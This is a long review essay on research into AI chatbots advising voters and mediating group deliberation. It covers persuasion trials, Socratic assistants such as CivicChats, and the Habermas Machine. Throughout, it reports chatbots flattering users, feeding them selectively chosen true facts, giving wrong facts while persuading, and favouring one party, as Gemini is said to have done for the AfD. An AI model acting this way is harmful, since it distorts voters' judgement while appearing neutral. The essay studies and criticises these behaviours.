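In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked with one of six leading models about either policy proposals or, for comparison, travel. The models were told to act only as discussion partners. About 44% of those who discussed policy thought the conversation had changed their views, though the shifts were modest compared with those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism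 had gone too far or not far enough. A version with no assigned position still moved opinions in a feminist direction. An assistant can therefore influence voters without being told to, but by less than the figures from *Nature* and *Science*.

In Pew's October survey, about 3% of American adults wanted a chatbot's help in choosing whom to vote for. If all their chatbots argued for the same presidential candidate, and one in 25 of these adults switched, roughly 12 American adults in 10,000 would change their choice. That could decide a very close race but few others. The number could be much larger for a ballot measure, where people's views are less settled.

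### Between informing and persuading

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By this standard, the experimental chatbots mostly persuaded people but sometimes manipulated them, since many of the facts they gave were wrong. Persuasion is harder to separate from informing, because both use reasons that people can inspect. In the British knowledge trials, people learned as much from chatbots instructed to persuade as from a search engine.

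The difference between informing and persuading lies mainly in how the chatbot selects its facts. Suppose Joan, the Oakland tenant, asks about Proposition 33. If the assistant explains that state law stops her city from capping the rent on her brother's house, it has informed her. If it then gives her five studies in which rent control reduced construction and none in which it kept tenants in their homes, it is persuading her, even if it describes all five correctly. Joan could check all five and still not notice that the assistant had left others out.

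Framing has a similar effect. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased chatbots changed how people would divide a public budget, even against their own party's leanings. The biased models used similar persuasive techniques but differed in whether they presented an issue as one of security or fairness. Recognising the bias gave people little protection. This seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that a warning helped, but their strongest warning appeared before the conversation and showed OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party. People may find it easier to resist a chatbot they distrust from the start than to discount a bias they notice during the conversation.

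One practical test is whether the chatbot would have given the same facts to someone on the other side. A single user can't easily find out, but an outside auditor can send identical questions from invented users with different politics and compare the answers. Velez and colleagues note that hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's replies, so regular audits could detect it.

Hewitt and colleagues propose another test, which compares a chatbot's influence with that of a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Researchers measure the participants' opinions before and after. Across 65 proposals, the chatbots tended to move average opinion in the same direction as earlier polls had. This is encouraging, because the polls are a fairly respectable way to change people's minds. But the chatbots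 did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans, as the polls had. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the chatbots agreed with users more than a neighbour with different politics would have, though they did not test this.

### When agreement looks like neutrality

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on the effects of sycophancy, with 3,285 Americans. People discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare with a chatbot. Some chatbots had instructions to affirm the user's view, and others to question it. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, including a comparison group that talked about cats and dogs.

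After a short conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Users may therefore call a chatbot neutral only because it agrees with them, and a supporter and an opponent of gun control could both call the same sycophantic chatbot fair.

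In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues compared chatbots that gave facts supporting the user's side with chatbots that only validated the user's opinion. Users became more extreme and certain mainly because of the one-sided facts, but enjoyed the chatbots mainly because of the validation. This helps to explain why Frantzi and colleagues found that sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes in their opinions. They measured sycophancy more by the chatbot's manner, such as praise and softened criticism, than by its choice of evidence. Nearly all of their chatbots were also sycophantic, and with so little variation an effect would be hard to detect.

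One-sided evidence can mislead people even if it is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants had to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were all even. People who saw random examples that fitted the rule discovered it nearly five times as often as those who asked an unmodified chatbot, which mostly gave examples that fitted their own guess. Someone who guessed "multiples of four" might see 8, 12 and 20, which all fit the rule, and never learn that 6 fits it too. Similarly, a voter who asks for evidence that her party's housing policy works might see only true evidence in its favour and never learn of the evidence against it.

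User satisfaction is a poor measure of how well a chatbot helps voters. People enjoy validation, which may teach them nothing, and Enríquez and colleagues warn that users may prefer it to challenge, and simplification to nuance. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, users rated the chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative than those that debunked them. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the models they tested changed people's views, yet users rated GPT-5 well below some of the others. The favourable ratings in the Stanford trial are therefore weak evidence that the guide treated the candidates fairly. A company that trains its assistant on user ratings will tend to make it more sycophantic.

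Better measures would include how much people know afterwards and whether they can state the best argument against their own choice, though both are harder to collect than a thumbs-up.

### What happens when many voters share an adviser

So far, the evidence concerns individual voters. Advice that improves each person's vote can still make the election result worse if many people receive the same advice. The French mathematician Condorcet provided a way to see this in 1785. His jury theorem makes four assumptions:

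- There are two options, and one of them is right for everyone.
- Each voter has the same probability of choosing it, and this is above one half.
- Voters make their mistakes independently of each other.
- Everyone votes for the option they believe is right.

Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

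If 1,001 voters are each right with probability 0.55, on average 1,001 × 0.55 ≈ 551 of them will vote for the right option. The count typically differs from this average by about √(1,001 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 16, the standard deviation. The majority is wrong only if the count is 500 or fewer, which is more than three standard deviations below the average, so it is right about 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose that 200 of these voters follow a chatbot that is right with probability 0.7. The other 801 still decide for themselves and cast about 441 right votes, give or take 14. If the chatbot is right, the right option gets about 641 votes and wins easily. If the chatbot is wrong, the right option gets only about 441, which is 60 short of a majority, and random variation almost never closes a gap that large. The majority is therefore right only about 70% of the time, as often as the chatbot. Yet each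 follower's own chance of being right has risen from 55% to 70%, and the average voter's from 55% to 58%.

As in Downs's argument about ignorance, what makes sense for each voter produces a worse result for all. No voter can fix this alone, because a follower who goes back to deciding for herself is more likely to vote wrongly and has almost no effect on the outcome.

The share of voters who must follow a mistaken adviser to overturn a result depends on how likely the other voters are to be right. In a large electorate where that probability is 0.55, the adviser can overturn the result once about 9% follow it. If the probability is 0.51, 2% is enough. Heavy reliance could also lower that probability, if people who always ask an adviser lose some of their own skill.

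The starting point of 99.9% is unrealistic, though, because voters have never been independent. They read the same newspapers and follow the same parties. A shared adviser can also help when most people are mistaken. If each of the 1,001 voters has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right in about one election in a thousand. If 200 of them followed the same chatbot, the majority would be right about 70% of the time.

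A sycophantic adviser would do no harm in this model, but it would not correct anyone's mistakes. If it told all its users that they were right, they would vote as they had intended, and their mistakes would stay independent.

If the 200 followers split evenly between two chatbots that make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 91% of the time. With five such chatbots, it is right about 96% of the time. This large improvement depends on the chatbots being wrong about different things. If all five are always wrong together, the figure falls back to 70%. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how six models from six companies affected users' opinions, but they could have missed moderate differences because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. Still, models that learn from much the same text are likely to share some mistakes. Enríquez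 and colleagues note that people tend to treat related sources as independent, so a voter who gets the same answer from three chatbots may become much more confident than she should be.

A good assistant might tell Joan to vote yes on rent control and her brother to vote no, because they want different things. If it misunderstands Joan's priorities, her brother's vote is unaffected, so such mistakes are mostly independent. But both rely on the same account of what the measure would do. If that account is wrong, or the model favours one side, as Gemini favoured the AfD in its advice to German voters, the error affects many users at once.

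Condorcet's theorem only applies if one option is right for everyone, and many political choices aren't like that. Whether rent control would reduce building in Oakland is a difficult factual question, but how much weight to give current tenants compared with people still looking for a flat is a question of values. The majority can't be wrong about the second question in Condorcet's sense, so the calculation of 70% is meaningless there. A shared adviser could still do damage by moving thousands of people towards the same weighting without their noticing. Most ballot measures raise both kinds of question, and an assistant that keeps them apart could tell Joan what economists expect to happen and then ask how much it matters to her.

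## Assistants that question the voter instead of answering

Most of the assistants described so far answer voters' questions. An assistant can also ask questions and leave the voter to work out the answers, a method called Socratic dialogue. An assistant that mainly asks questions has fewer chances to get a fact wrong, and it leaves the judging to the voter. But answering its questions takes effort, which many voters are trying to save.

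### CivicChats

Researchers at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University built CivicChats, a website where voters can discuss ballot measures with an LLM. It has three modes. In the Q&A mode, the chatbot explains what a measure does and the main considerations. In the argumentative mode, it makes a strong case against the user's position. In the reflective mode, it asks users which values lie behind their reaction, what their view is based on and what might change their mind. The chatbot can use Ballotpedia's information on each measure and search the web.

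Users can record their position as yes, no or undecided, and update it as they go. This lets a voter see whether the conversation changed her mind. It could also make her less likely to change it, because clicking "yes" before reading anything is an initial decision, and the team's own account, *CivicChats*, notes that people find initial decisions hard to revise.

Team member Mourad Heddaya explains the purpose in the University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* He says "endorsements replace deliberation rather than facilitate it", and that AI assistants tend to accept the user's framing and move too quickly to a tidy answer. Lupia would probably disagree about endorsements, but he judges voters by their choices, while Heddaya cares whether they weighed the reasons.

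### One measure, two conversations

Suppose Joan, the Oakland tenant, is also voting on an invented measure that would raise the maximum jail sentence for repeat shoplifting from one year to two. She tells an assistant that she will probably vote yes because her local pharmacy now locks up its shampoo.

An assistant that answers might say that supporters expect longer sentences to deter repeat thieves, while opponents expect them to cost $40 million a year and deter very few. It might add that a yes vote fits Joan's concern about theft. She can read this in half a minute and learn something from it, but the assistant, rather than Joan, has connected the facts to her vote.

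An assistant that questions voters might ask Joan whether she expects longer sentences to reduce theft or thinks repeat thieves deserve them anyway. She hasn't separated the two before, and writes that she mainly wants the thefts to stop. The assistant asks whether she would still vote yes if theft had not fallen in states that made the same change. She decides she wouldn't, then realises she doesn't know whether it fell.

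In the second conversation, Joan learned what her vote depends on, but not the fact she needs. More questions wouldn't give her that fact, so she now needs an assistant that answers. If she had replied that repeat thieves deserve two years whatever the effect on crime, the figures from other states would have mattered much less to her.

### Scoring the chatbot and testing the voter

To check how the chatbot behaves, the team built CivicEval, in which a separate model reads whole conversations and scores them against checklists. In the Q&A mode, the chatbot should present the relevant considerations without favouring a side. In the other two modes, it should push back, but be open about disagreeing and avoid manipulative or leading language. CivicEval also checks for sycophancy. The team says that prompting a model to behave in these ways works but is often fragile, so it makes sense to keep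 checking.

CivicEval measures the chatbot's conduct but not the user's thinking. A chatbot that asks excellent questions could get full marks even if the user answers "not sure" to every one. The judging model may also share the chatbot's political lean and could then miss a slanted question.

The team is running a preregistered study that compares the three modes with methods that don't involve a chatbot. It will measure how well people understand a measure and its trade-offs, how confident they are in their decision, how good their reasons are, and whether any of this lasts a month. No results seem to be out yet, so nobody has shown that good conduct by the chatbot improves voters' reasoning. The confidence results will be hard to interpret, because confidence can fall when a voter thinks about the decision, as Joan's did, and can rise without good reason, as it did in people who used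 sycophantic chatbots.

### Experiments with Socratic dialogue

Researchers have tested other chatbots that question people more thoroughly. *Beyond argumentation* (Enríquez, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants on divisive American policy issues. An LLM asked participants for arguments supporting their own position and added no outside information.

The first experiment was about gun regulation and mental health. Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered a trial that appears to be the same one, with a plan to assign 300 people to each of five conditions:

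- **Socratic dialogue:** an LLM asked open-ended questions about the person's argument and gave no opinions of its own.
- **Reflective paragraph:** the person wrote four or five sentences in support of their view, without AI.
- **Emotion regulation:** an LLM asked about the person's feelings on the issue and helped them to manage those feelings.
- **Grammar correction:** an LLM corrected the person's writing but said nothing about the content.
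- **Waiting:** the person did nothing for two minutes.

These are good comparisons because the grammar condition shows the effect of using any LLM, and the paragraph shows what people can do alone. Enríquez found that Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than the paragraph or either of the other two LLMs.

The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter ID. Participants with extreme views again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, which is reassuring because moving a slider on a survey takes no effort. A month later, only some of the effects remained. Little carried over to issues that participants hadn't discussed.

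Enríquez also analysed the transcripts to find out why people moderated their views. They had considered other perspectives more, and better arguments did not seem to be the reason. This is surprising because theories of deliberation give good arguments a lot of credit, and because the chatbot had asked people to defend their own side. Research reviewed in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that listing reasons for a view tends to strengthen it, while explaining step by step how a policy would work tends to weaken it, because people discover how little they know. Perhaps the chatbot's follow-up questions moved people from listing to explaining. That would also explain the weaker effect of the paragraph, which only asked for support.

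*DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025) describes the platform that hosted these experiments and reports that Socratic dialogue made people's arguments more thoughtful. The two findings are compatible, because people may have argued better but become more moderate for another reason. The thoughtfulness score includes diversity as well as clarity, coherence and depth, so it could rise just because people mentioned other points of view.

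Participants felt equally in control of their opinions in all conditions. This is weaker evidence of independence than it sounds, since a person who answers a leading question may well feel that she reached the conclusion herself. The effects were concentrated among people who had little confidence in their views, were easily influenced by political leaders and rarely talked to supporters of the other party. They may never have examined their opinions before, in which case the questions gave them a useful opportunity to do so, or they may have been the easiest people to lead. Researchers could test this by asking them to explain their new position and checking whether they give reasons that the chatbot's questions hadn't already suggested.

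Moderation also may not be the right goal. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) raises this doubt about chatbots designed to reduce polarisation. Someone who firmly opposes the death penalty and can answer the best arguments for it has judged the matter at least as well as someone with a moderate view.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how people behaved in a later discussion. They assigned each of 1,173 Americans one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by police. One group then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. If they asked it for facts, it told them to look those up. A second group answered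 much the same questions in writing, without AI, and a third watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed their assigned policy by text in groups of three.

An LLM rated the discussions for qualities such as justification, respect for counterarguments and attempts to find agreement. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected in writing. With the first difference, a randomly chosen chatbot group would score higher than a randomly chosen video group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot made no difference. The same model asked the questions and rated the discussions, so it might have favoured the style it had encouraged. But Li and colleagues found good agreement when they compared its ratings with another model's and had people check 108 messages.

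The improvement came mainly from groups whose members disagreed about the policy. People who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for opponents and a better understanding of how those opponents reasoned. They tended to change their opinions while reflecting, whereas people in the other two conditions did so after the group discussion. A voter who has nobody to argue with might therefore get some of the benefit of a discussion from being questioned, although we can't tell from the study whether these earlier changes were as well considered.

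Arguing with people may also help, but in a different way. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 Americans chat with versions of a chatbot about topics such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. Versions that argued against people's views made those views less extreme. One that also asked questions and was more accepting of other opinions made people more aware of the limits of their own knowledge. This suggests that CivicChats' argumentative and reflective modes might have different effects. But the chatbot's accepting manner, rather than its questions, may explain part of the increased awareness.

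### Whether answers weaken the skill of judging

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. It saves effort, but people who stop practising a skill may lose it. Enríquez and colleagues worry that citizens who let LLMs form their opinions will develop less coherent preferences and become less able to reason independently. They cite, among other studies, Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), which found that people who used AI tools more tended to do worse on critical thinking.

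Gerlich's result is a correlation. AI tools may weaken critical thinking, but people who dislike hard thinking may also be more inclined to use them. Age or education could also affect both AI use and critical thinking. To separate these explanations, researchers have to randomly assign who uses the tools.

Experiments of this kind have produced mixed results. In a series of experiments with 10,462 participants in total, Melumad and Yun found that people gained shallower knowledge from LLM summaries than from web searches. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, expected a similar result for debated topics. They asked 194 people to research a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Before and after the research, participants listed arguments for and against and explained their own position.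 The explanations were scored from 0 to 4 for coherence and for the perspectives they mentioned.

Chatbot users did not add significantly fewer new arguments or reason significantly worse. They also spent more time with their tool than search users did, which doesn't fit the idea that they were avoiding work. But with fewer than 100 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a smaller harm. Most people also already know the arguments about school uniforms, and the harm might be greater for an unfamiliar ballot measure, where a voter relies on the tool for nearly everything.

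These experiments compare what people learned in one session, not whether they lost a skill. To test for that loss, researchers would have to give some voters an answering assistant for several months, take it away, and compare their judgement of a new measure with that of voters who had never had it. BallotBot's users remembered as much as readers of the voter guide a week later, but a single session is too short to weaken anyone's judgement. There is some evidence that people learn less deeply from ready-made answers, and it is plausible that such answers also erode the ability to judge, but this is untested.

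### Exercising a skill or bypassing it

DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, has tried to work out which uses of AI would have this effect. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) describe seven capacities people need to deliberate: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. They call these "muscles" because they think people strengthen them with use and lose them without it.

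Chwalisz and colleagues use a test from the scientist David Krakauer, which is whether an ability remains when the tool is taken away. People who have trained with an abacus are still good at arithmetic without one, so the abacus complements their ability. If an ability gets worse without the tool, the tool was competing with it. The table shows how they apply this test to the four capacities that matter most to someone preparing to vote alone.

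| Capacity | AI use that exercises it | AI use that bypasses it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Asking people to state their values and notice tensions in their reasoning | Inferring a person's position from demographic data |
| Reasoning | Turning dense information into podcasts, videos or images | Weighing competing perspectives for people |
| Dialogue | Asking privately what value or experience someone is drawing on | Drafting a person's contribution for them |
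| Imagination | Finding earlier attempts and precedents, or returning questions | Asking a model what the future could look like and debating its answer |

Members of citizens' assemblies in Japan have already used one tool in the first group, an app called Cartographer. They used it after hearing from an expert and before talking in small groups. It prompts them to work out what they think and what they don't yet understand.

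By this account, Joan's second conversation exercised her self-reflection. The first bypassed her reasoning only in its last sentence, when the assistant told her that a yes vote fitted her concern. The rest was a summary she could still question, and Chwalisz and colleagues accept that summaries can be worth some loss of practice. They also point out that a calculator replaces mental arithmetic but makes harder mathematics possible. Similarly, an assistant that explains the cost of a measure may give a voter more time to consider whether it is fair.

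Chwalisz and colleagues admit that few of these tools have gone through Krakauer's test, so their table is mostly informed reasoning about what would happen. Enríquez's experiments offer a partial check. If being questioned trained a general skill, people should have become more reflective about other issues too, but there was very little sign of this after a month. One short conversation is hardly training. Still, a questioning chatbot may make people stop and think about one decision without improving how they approach others. That would be valuable, but voters would need the chatbot again at the next election.

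### Who would answer the questions

Li and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour to spend seven minutes reflecting on one policy. At seven minutes each, the 29 propositions on California's 1988 ballot would have taken a voter nearly three and a half hours, not counting the time needed to learn what each one did. Downs's voter already has little reason to read the guide and would have even less reason to answer an assistant's questions about the propositions.

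Even people who open such a chatbot may not engage with it. Zhu and colleagues found that some users of their German chatbot didn't realise they could reply with more than a word or two, despite an opening message inviting them to ask questions. They recommend that chatbots ask "why" when a user disagrees and offer an explanation when a user seems unsure. This might start a conversation with some users, but others wanted a quick result and will close the window.

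CivicChats lets people choose their mode, and Enríquez and colleagues also recommend making AI help optional. But voters who choose to be questioned probably already question themselves. Even if the CivicChats study finds that the reflective mode works very well, it might provide little evidence of how many voters would use that mode without an invitation from a researcher.

The voters most likely to leave may also have the most to gain. In Li and colleagues' study, reflecting in writing improved only the contributions of the best-prepared participants, while the chatbot improved contributions from participants at every level of preparation. The effects Enríquez found were also strongest among people who were initially unsure of their views.

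Questions can steer people as well as help them. An assistant could ask Joan whether she would still support longer sentences if they sent a teenager to jail for stealing nappies. It could also ask whether she would still oppose them if one man had robbed her pharmacy nine times. Neither question states anything false, and Joan can't look up whether a question is fair. An auditor could pose as voters on both sides and check that each gets equally hard questions. In the conversation above, the assistant asked Joan what would make her change her yes vote. It should also ask a no voter whether she would change her mind if theft had fallen in the other states. But even equally hard questions about deterrence draw both voters' attention away from the cost of the jails.

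A reasonable compromise would be for an assistant to answer by default and ask questions only where a vote depends on the voter's values. Joan may want only a short explanation of most of her ballot. On the sentencing measure, the assistant could ask whether she is more interested in deterrence or in punishment. Answering would take her less than a minute, and the assistant could use her answer to select the facts she needs.

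## AI help in group deliberation: the Habermas Machine and related trials

Li and colleagues found that a chatbot that questions people one at a time can prepare them for a group discussion. Other systems help with the discussion itself. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built to write statements that a divided group can endorse. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom.

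### How the machine writes a group statement

The participants never talk to each other. In groups of about five, they consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the system works like a mediator who meets each side in private. One question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant spends five minutes writing a private opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. An LLM reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
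3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if in an election, and shows participants the drafts that did best.
5. Participants rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
6. The system repeats the process with the criticisms added. Participants rank the revised statements and then choose between the best revision and the earlier winner.

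The simulated election uses a ranked-choice rule that compares statements in pairs, which stops similar statements from splitting the vote. Suppose three of the five people want the same compromise, and the LLM has worded it in three slightly different ways. If the system counted only first choices, each version might get one vote, and a rival statement with two votes would win. In pairwise comparisons, every version of the compromise beats the rival three to two.

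Under the same rule, however, a statement that three people rank first wins no matter how much the other two dislike it. Any extra protection for a minority has to come from the drafts or the criticisms. Participants also see only the drafts that survive the simulated election, so if the second model wrongly predicts someone's preferences from their paragraph, the group may never see a statement that person would have liked.

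### Comparison with human mediators

In 75 groups of six, Tessler and colleagues picked one member at random to act as mediator. They trained these mediators to write group statements and offered them a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for its greater length.

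The 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's summary nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages. The human mediators were amateurs, and their groups had no chance to criticise a draft. The result shows that the machine writes a somewhat better group statement than a briefed volunteer, and does so in seconds. A professional facilitator also asks questions and keeps a discussion going, which the experiment did not test.

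Participants preferred the statement revised using their criticisms to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. To test whether they just liked statements that came after more effort, the researchers gave another 50 groups some revisions from a version of the machine that did not have the criticisms. The groups ranked the revisions that used their criticisms higher.

### How opinions moved

Before and after the discussions, participants rated their agreement with a position such as "taxes are too high". The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentage who agreed and the percentage who disagreed. A group split three to two scores 20, and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person switching to the majority in one of every five discussions.

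Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their groups did not move closer together. One explanation for the difference is that a group statement shows people what they have in common, which is hard to see in five separate paragraphs. Another is that a well-written statement persuades its readers, as chatbots did in the experiments on persuasion. Human mediators' statements seemed to have a similar effect when groups preferred them to the machine's, so either explanation could apply to human writing too.

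Participants reported no change in their view in 60% of cases, and in 67% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own paragraph. These figures must overlap, so in at least a quarter of cases people thought the machine had left their view unchanged but expressed it better than they had.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a small online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on some questions opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not move. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of a group's statements and the direction in which its members moved. But the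 estimate did point towards a link, and the test covered little more than 120 discussions, so a small influence remains possible, and on asylum it could decide which side has a majority.

### Agreement found and agreement written

Older online tools look for agreement on statements that people wrote themselves. On Pol.is, participants post short statements and vote on each other's. Software groups the people who vote alike and picks out statements with support across the groups. Everyone counted as supporting a statement has voted for it. Enríquez and colleagues favour this kind of help, in which AI sorts and summarises contributions but does not "generate conclusions on participants' behalf".

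This approach can only find a compromise that somebody has already written. Suppose Oakland's tenants all write that the city should cap every rent, and its landlords all write that it should cap none. Both groups might accept a cap on older buildings only, but sorting the statements won't find that option because nobody posted it. A model that writes new statements could suggest it.

The main objection to having an AI write the group's statement is that a system trained to win approval may win it without much deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's point that Habermas did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it. This is a good answer in principle, but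 they trained the machine to maximise endorsement, and vague wording can also win endorsement.

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) calls the machine's success "underdetermined" for a similar reason. High rankings could mean that participants worked through each other's reasons, or only that the model found words acceptable to all of them. Flechtner suggests telling these apart with the Deliberative Reason Index, which researchers have used in citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of arguments and rank some policies. For each pair of people, one correlation measures how similar their ratings are and another measures how similar their rankings are. The index equals 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations.

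Suppose Joan, the Oakland tenant, and her landlord brother rate the arguments about rent control very differently (a correlation of −0.6) and rank the policies almost as differently (−0.5). The gap is 0.1, so they score 0.8. Their score is high because they disagree about the policies about as much as they do about the arguments. Another pair might rank the policies nearly alike (0.9), though their ratings of the arguments have little in common (0.3). Their gap is 0.6, so they score −0.2 even though they agree on what to do.

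The Habermas Machine trials did not report this index, so the question is still open. Flechtner's evidence comes from groups of AI agents talking to each other, and the index changed much less in these groups than in human assemblies. That is a reason not to let such agents deliberate in people's place, but we can infer little from it about people who use an AI mediator.

Choosing among existing statements also involves judgement. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) includes a prompt for an LLM to pick a consensus statement from 100 and to avoid "extreme or polarizing framing". A model following this prompt might pass over a blunt statement that most people would support.

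A project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders combined the two approaches. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes how an LLM separated out the ideas in participants' own bridging statements and rewrote each one clearly while keeping the participants' words and phrases. Language experts compared the results with the originals, and the statements were revised further until a group representing all sides considered them fair. This process keeps a visible link between the final text and the people whose statements it draws on, but it takes much more human work.

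The difference between finding agreement and writing it matters most to people who were not in the group. The five members of a Habermas Machine group have all ranked the statement and had a chance to criticise it. If a council then presented that statement as the view of the whole city, it would claim the approval of people who had never read it.

### From five people to thousands

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), by members of the DeepMind team and co-authors, addresses the question of scale. It starts from what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma: it is hard to achieve wide participation, political equality and thoughtful deliberation together. Elections provide participation and equality, while small citizen forums provide equality and deliberation. The paper argues that AI mediation could ease this conflict, but says much of this still needs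 testing.

On participation, the Habermas Machine team points out that recent models can read thousands of opinions at once, which no human mediator could do, but its experiments used groups of no more than five. The team accepts that statements for much larger groups might be short and bland, and that people would struggle to check whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions contained invented ones. Participants still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) would shift this work to AI agents acting in their absence.

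One proposed solution is to work in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But minority views could be lost between layers. If one resident in ten holds a certain view and these people are spread evenly, each is alone at their table. If every table's statement left out the view, the next layer would not include an opinion held by 100 people.

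Everyone's predicted ranking counts equally, but the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. The team suggests letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. This is sensible, because counting rankings equally does little for people whose rankings are predicted wrongly.

Their case is weakest on the quality of deliberation. The machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement, and the online assembly had no expert testimony. The team proposes adding an assistant that supplies vetted information or helps people express themselves, but warns that it could also steer them. They also accept that people who never meet may miss the chance to build trust, and that some might misstate their views to shift the statement in their favour. It is not known whether people would take part in good faith if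 a real decision depended on the result. The team intends the statements as proposals for people to accept or reject, not as binding policy.

### What happens to minority views

In the original experiments, the minority side made up 29% of a group on average. Tessler and colleagues placed each opinion and each group statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree" and estimated how much weight the statement gave to each side. The first statements gave the minority a weight of 0.29, equal to its share of the group. The statements revised after criticism gave it 0.36. People's opinions still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

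AI summaries do worse when nobody gets to criticise them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test of 18 LLMs. In two case studies, the models summarised 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers trained a small model on human ratings to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary captured each opinion. Scores were lower for the opinions of people who thought most Americans disagreed with them, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The gap on tariffs is about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst models.

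The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. These scored about 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI, while randomly chosen opinions showed almost no gap. The unusual opinions hardly overlapped with those of people who felt they were in the minority. One person who felt in the minority was unsure about tariffs, which is a common position. Another person argued that tariffs restart conversations about race, which is a rare view, but did not think of it as unusual. Placing a statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree", as the DeepMind team did, cannot show whether the statement includes a rare reason like this.

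These gaps are uncertain because the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with those of human raters (about 0.48), and the model might miss an unusual opinion that a summary does include. Some omissions are also reasonable. For example, a summary for policymakers can probably leave out that one respondent used AI to help ferment kombucha.

Defenders of AI mediation can reply that participants are free to criticise and reject a draft, and the rise from 0.29 to 0.36 suggests that this works in a group of five. It would be harder in a group of 1,000, where someone would have to notice a missing view and object, and the model would then have to summarise that objection along with hundreds of others. Rejecting a draft helps only if a better one is available and enough other people prefer it. People who feel outnumbered may also express their views less confidently, as they did in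 the summary study.

An AI system could raise the missing objections. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), junior members of a group were more satisfied and felt less marginalised when an AI posted its own counterarguments. Posting these seemed safer than paraphrasing the junior members' private messages for the group. But the AI's objections may not be the ones the junior members hold. A simpler safeguard for large consultations would be to publish the original comments next to the summary, so anyone could look for what it left out.

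### Better conversations without agreement

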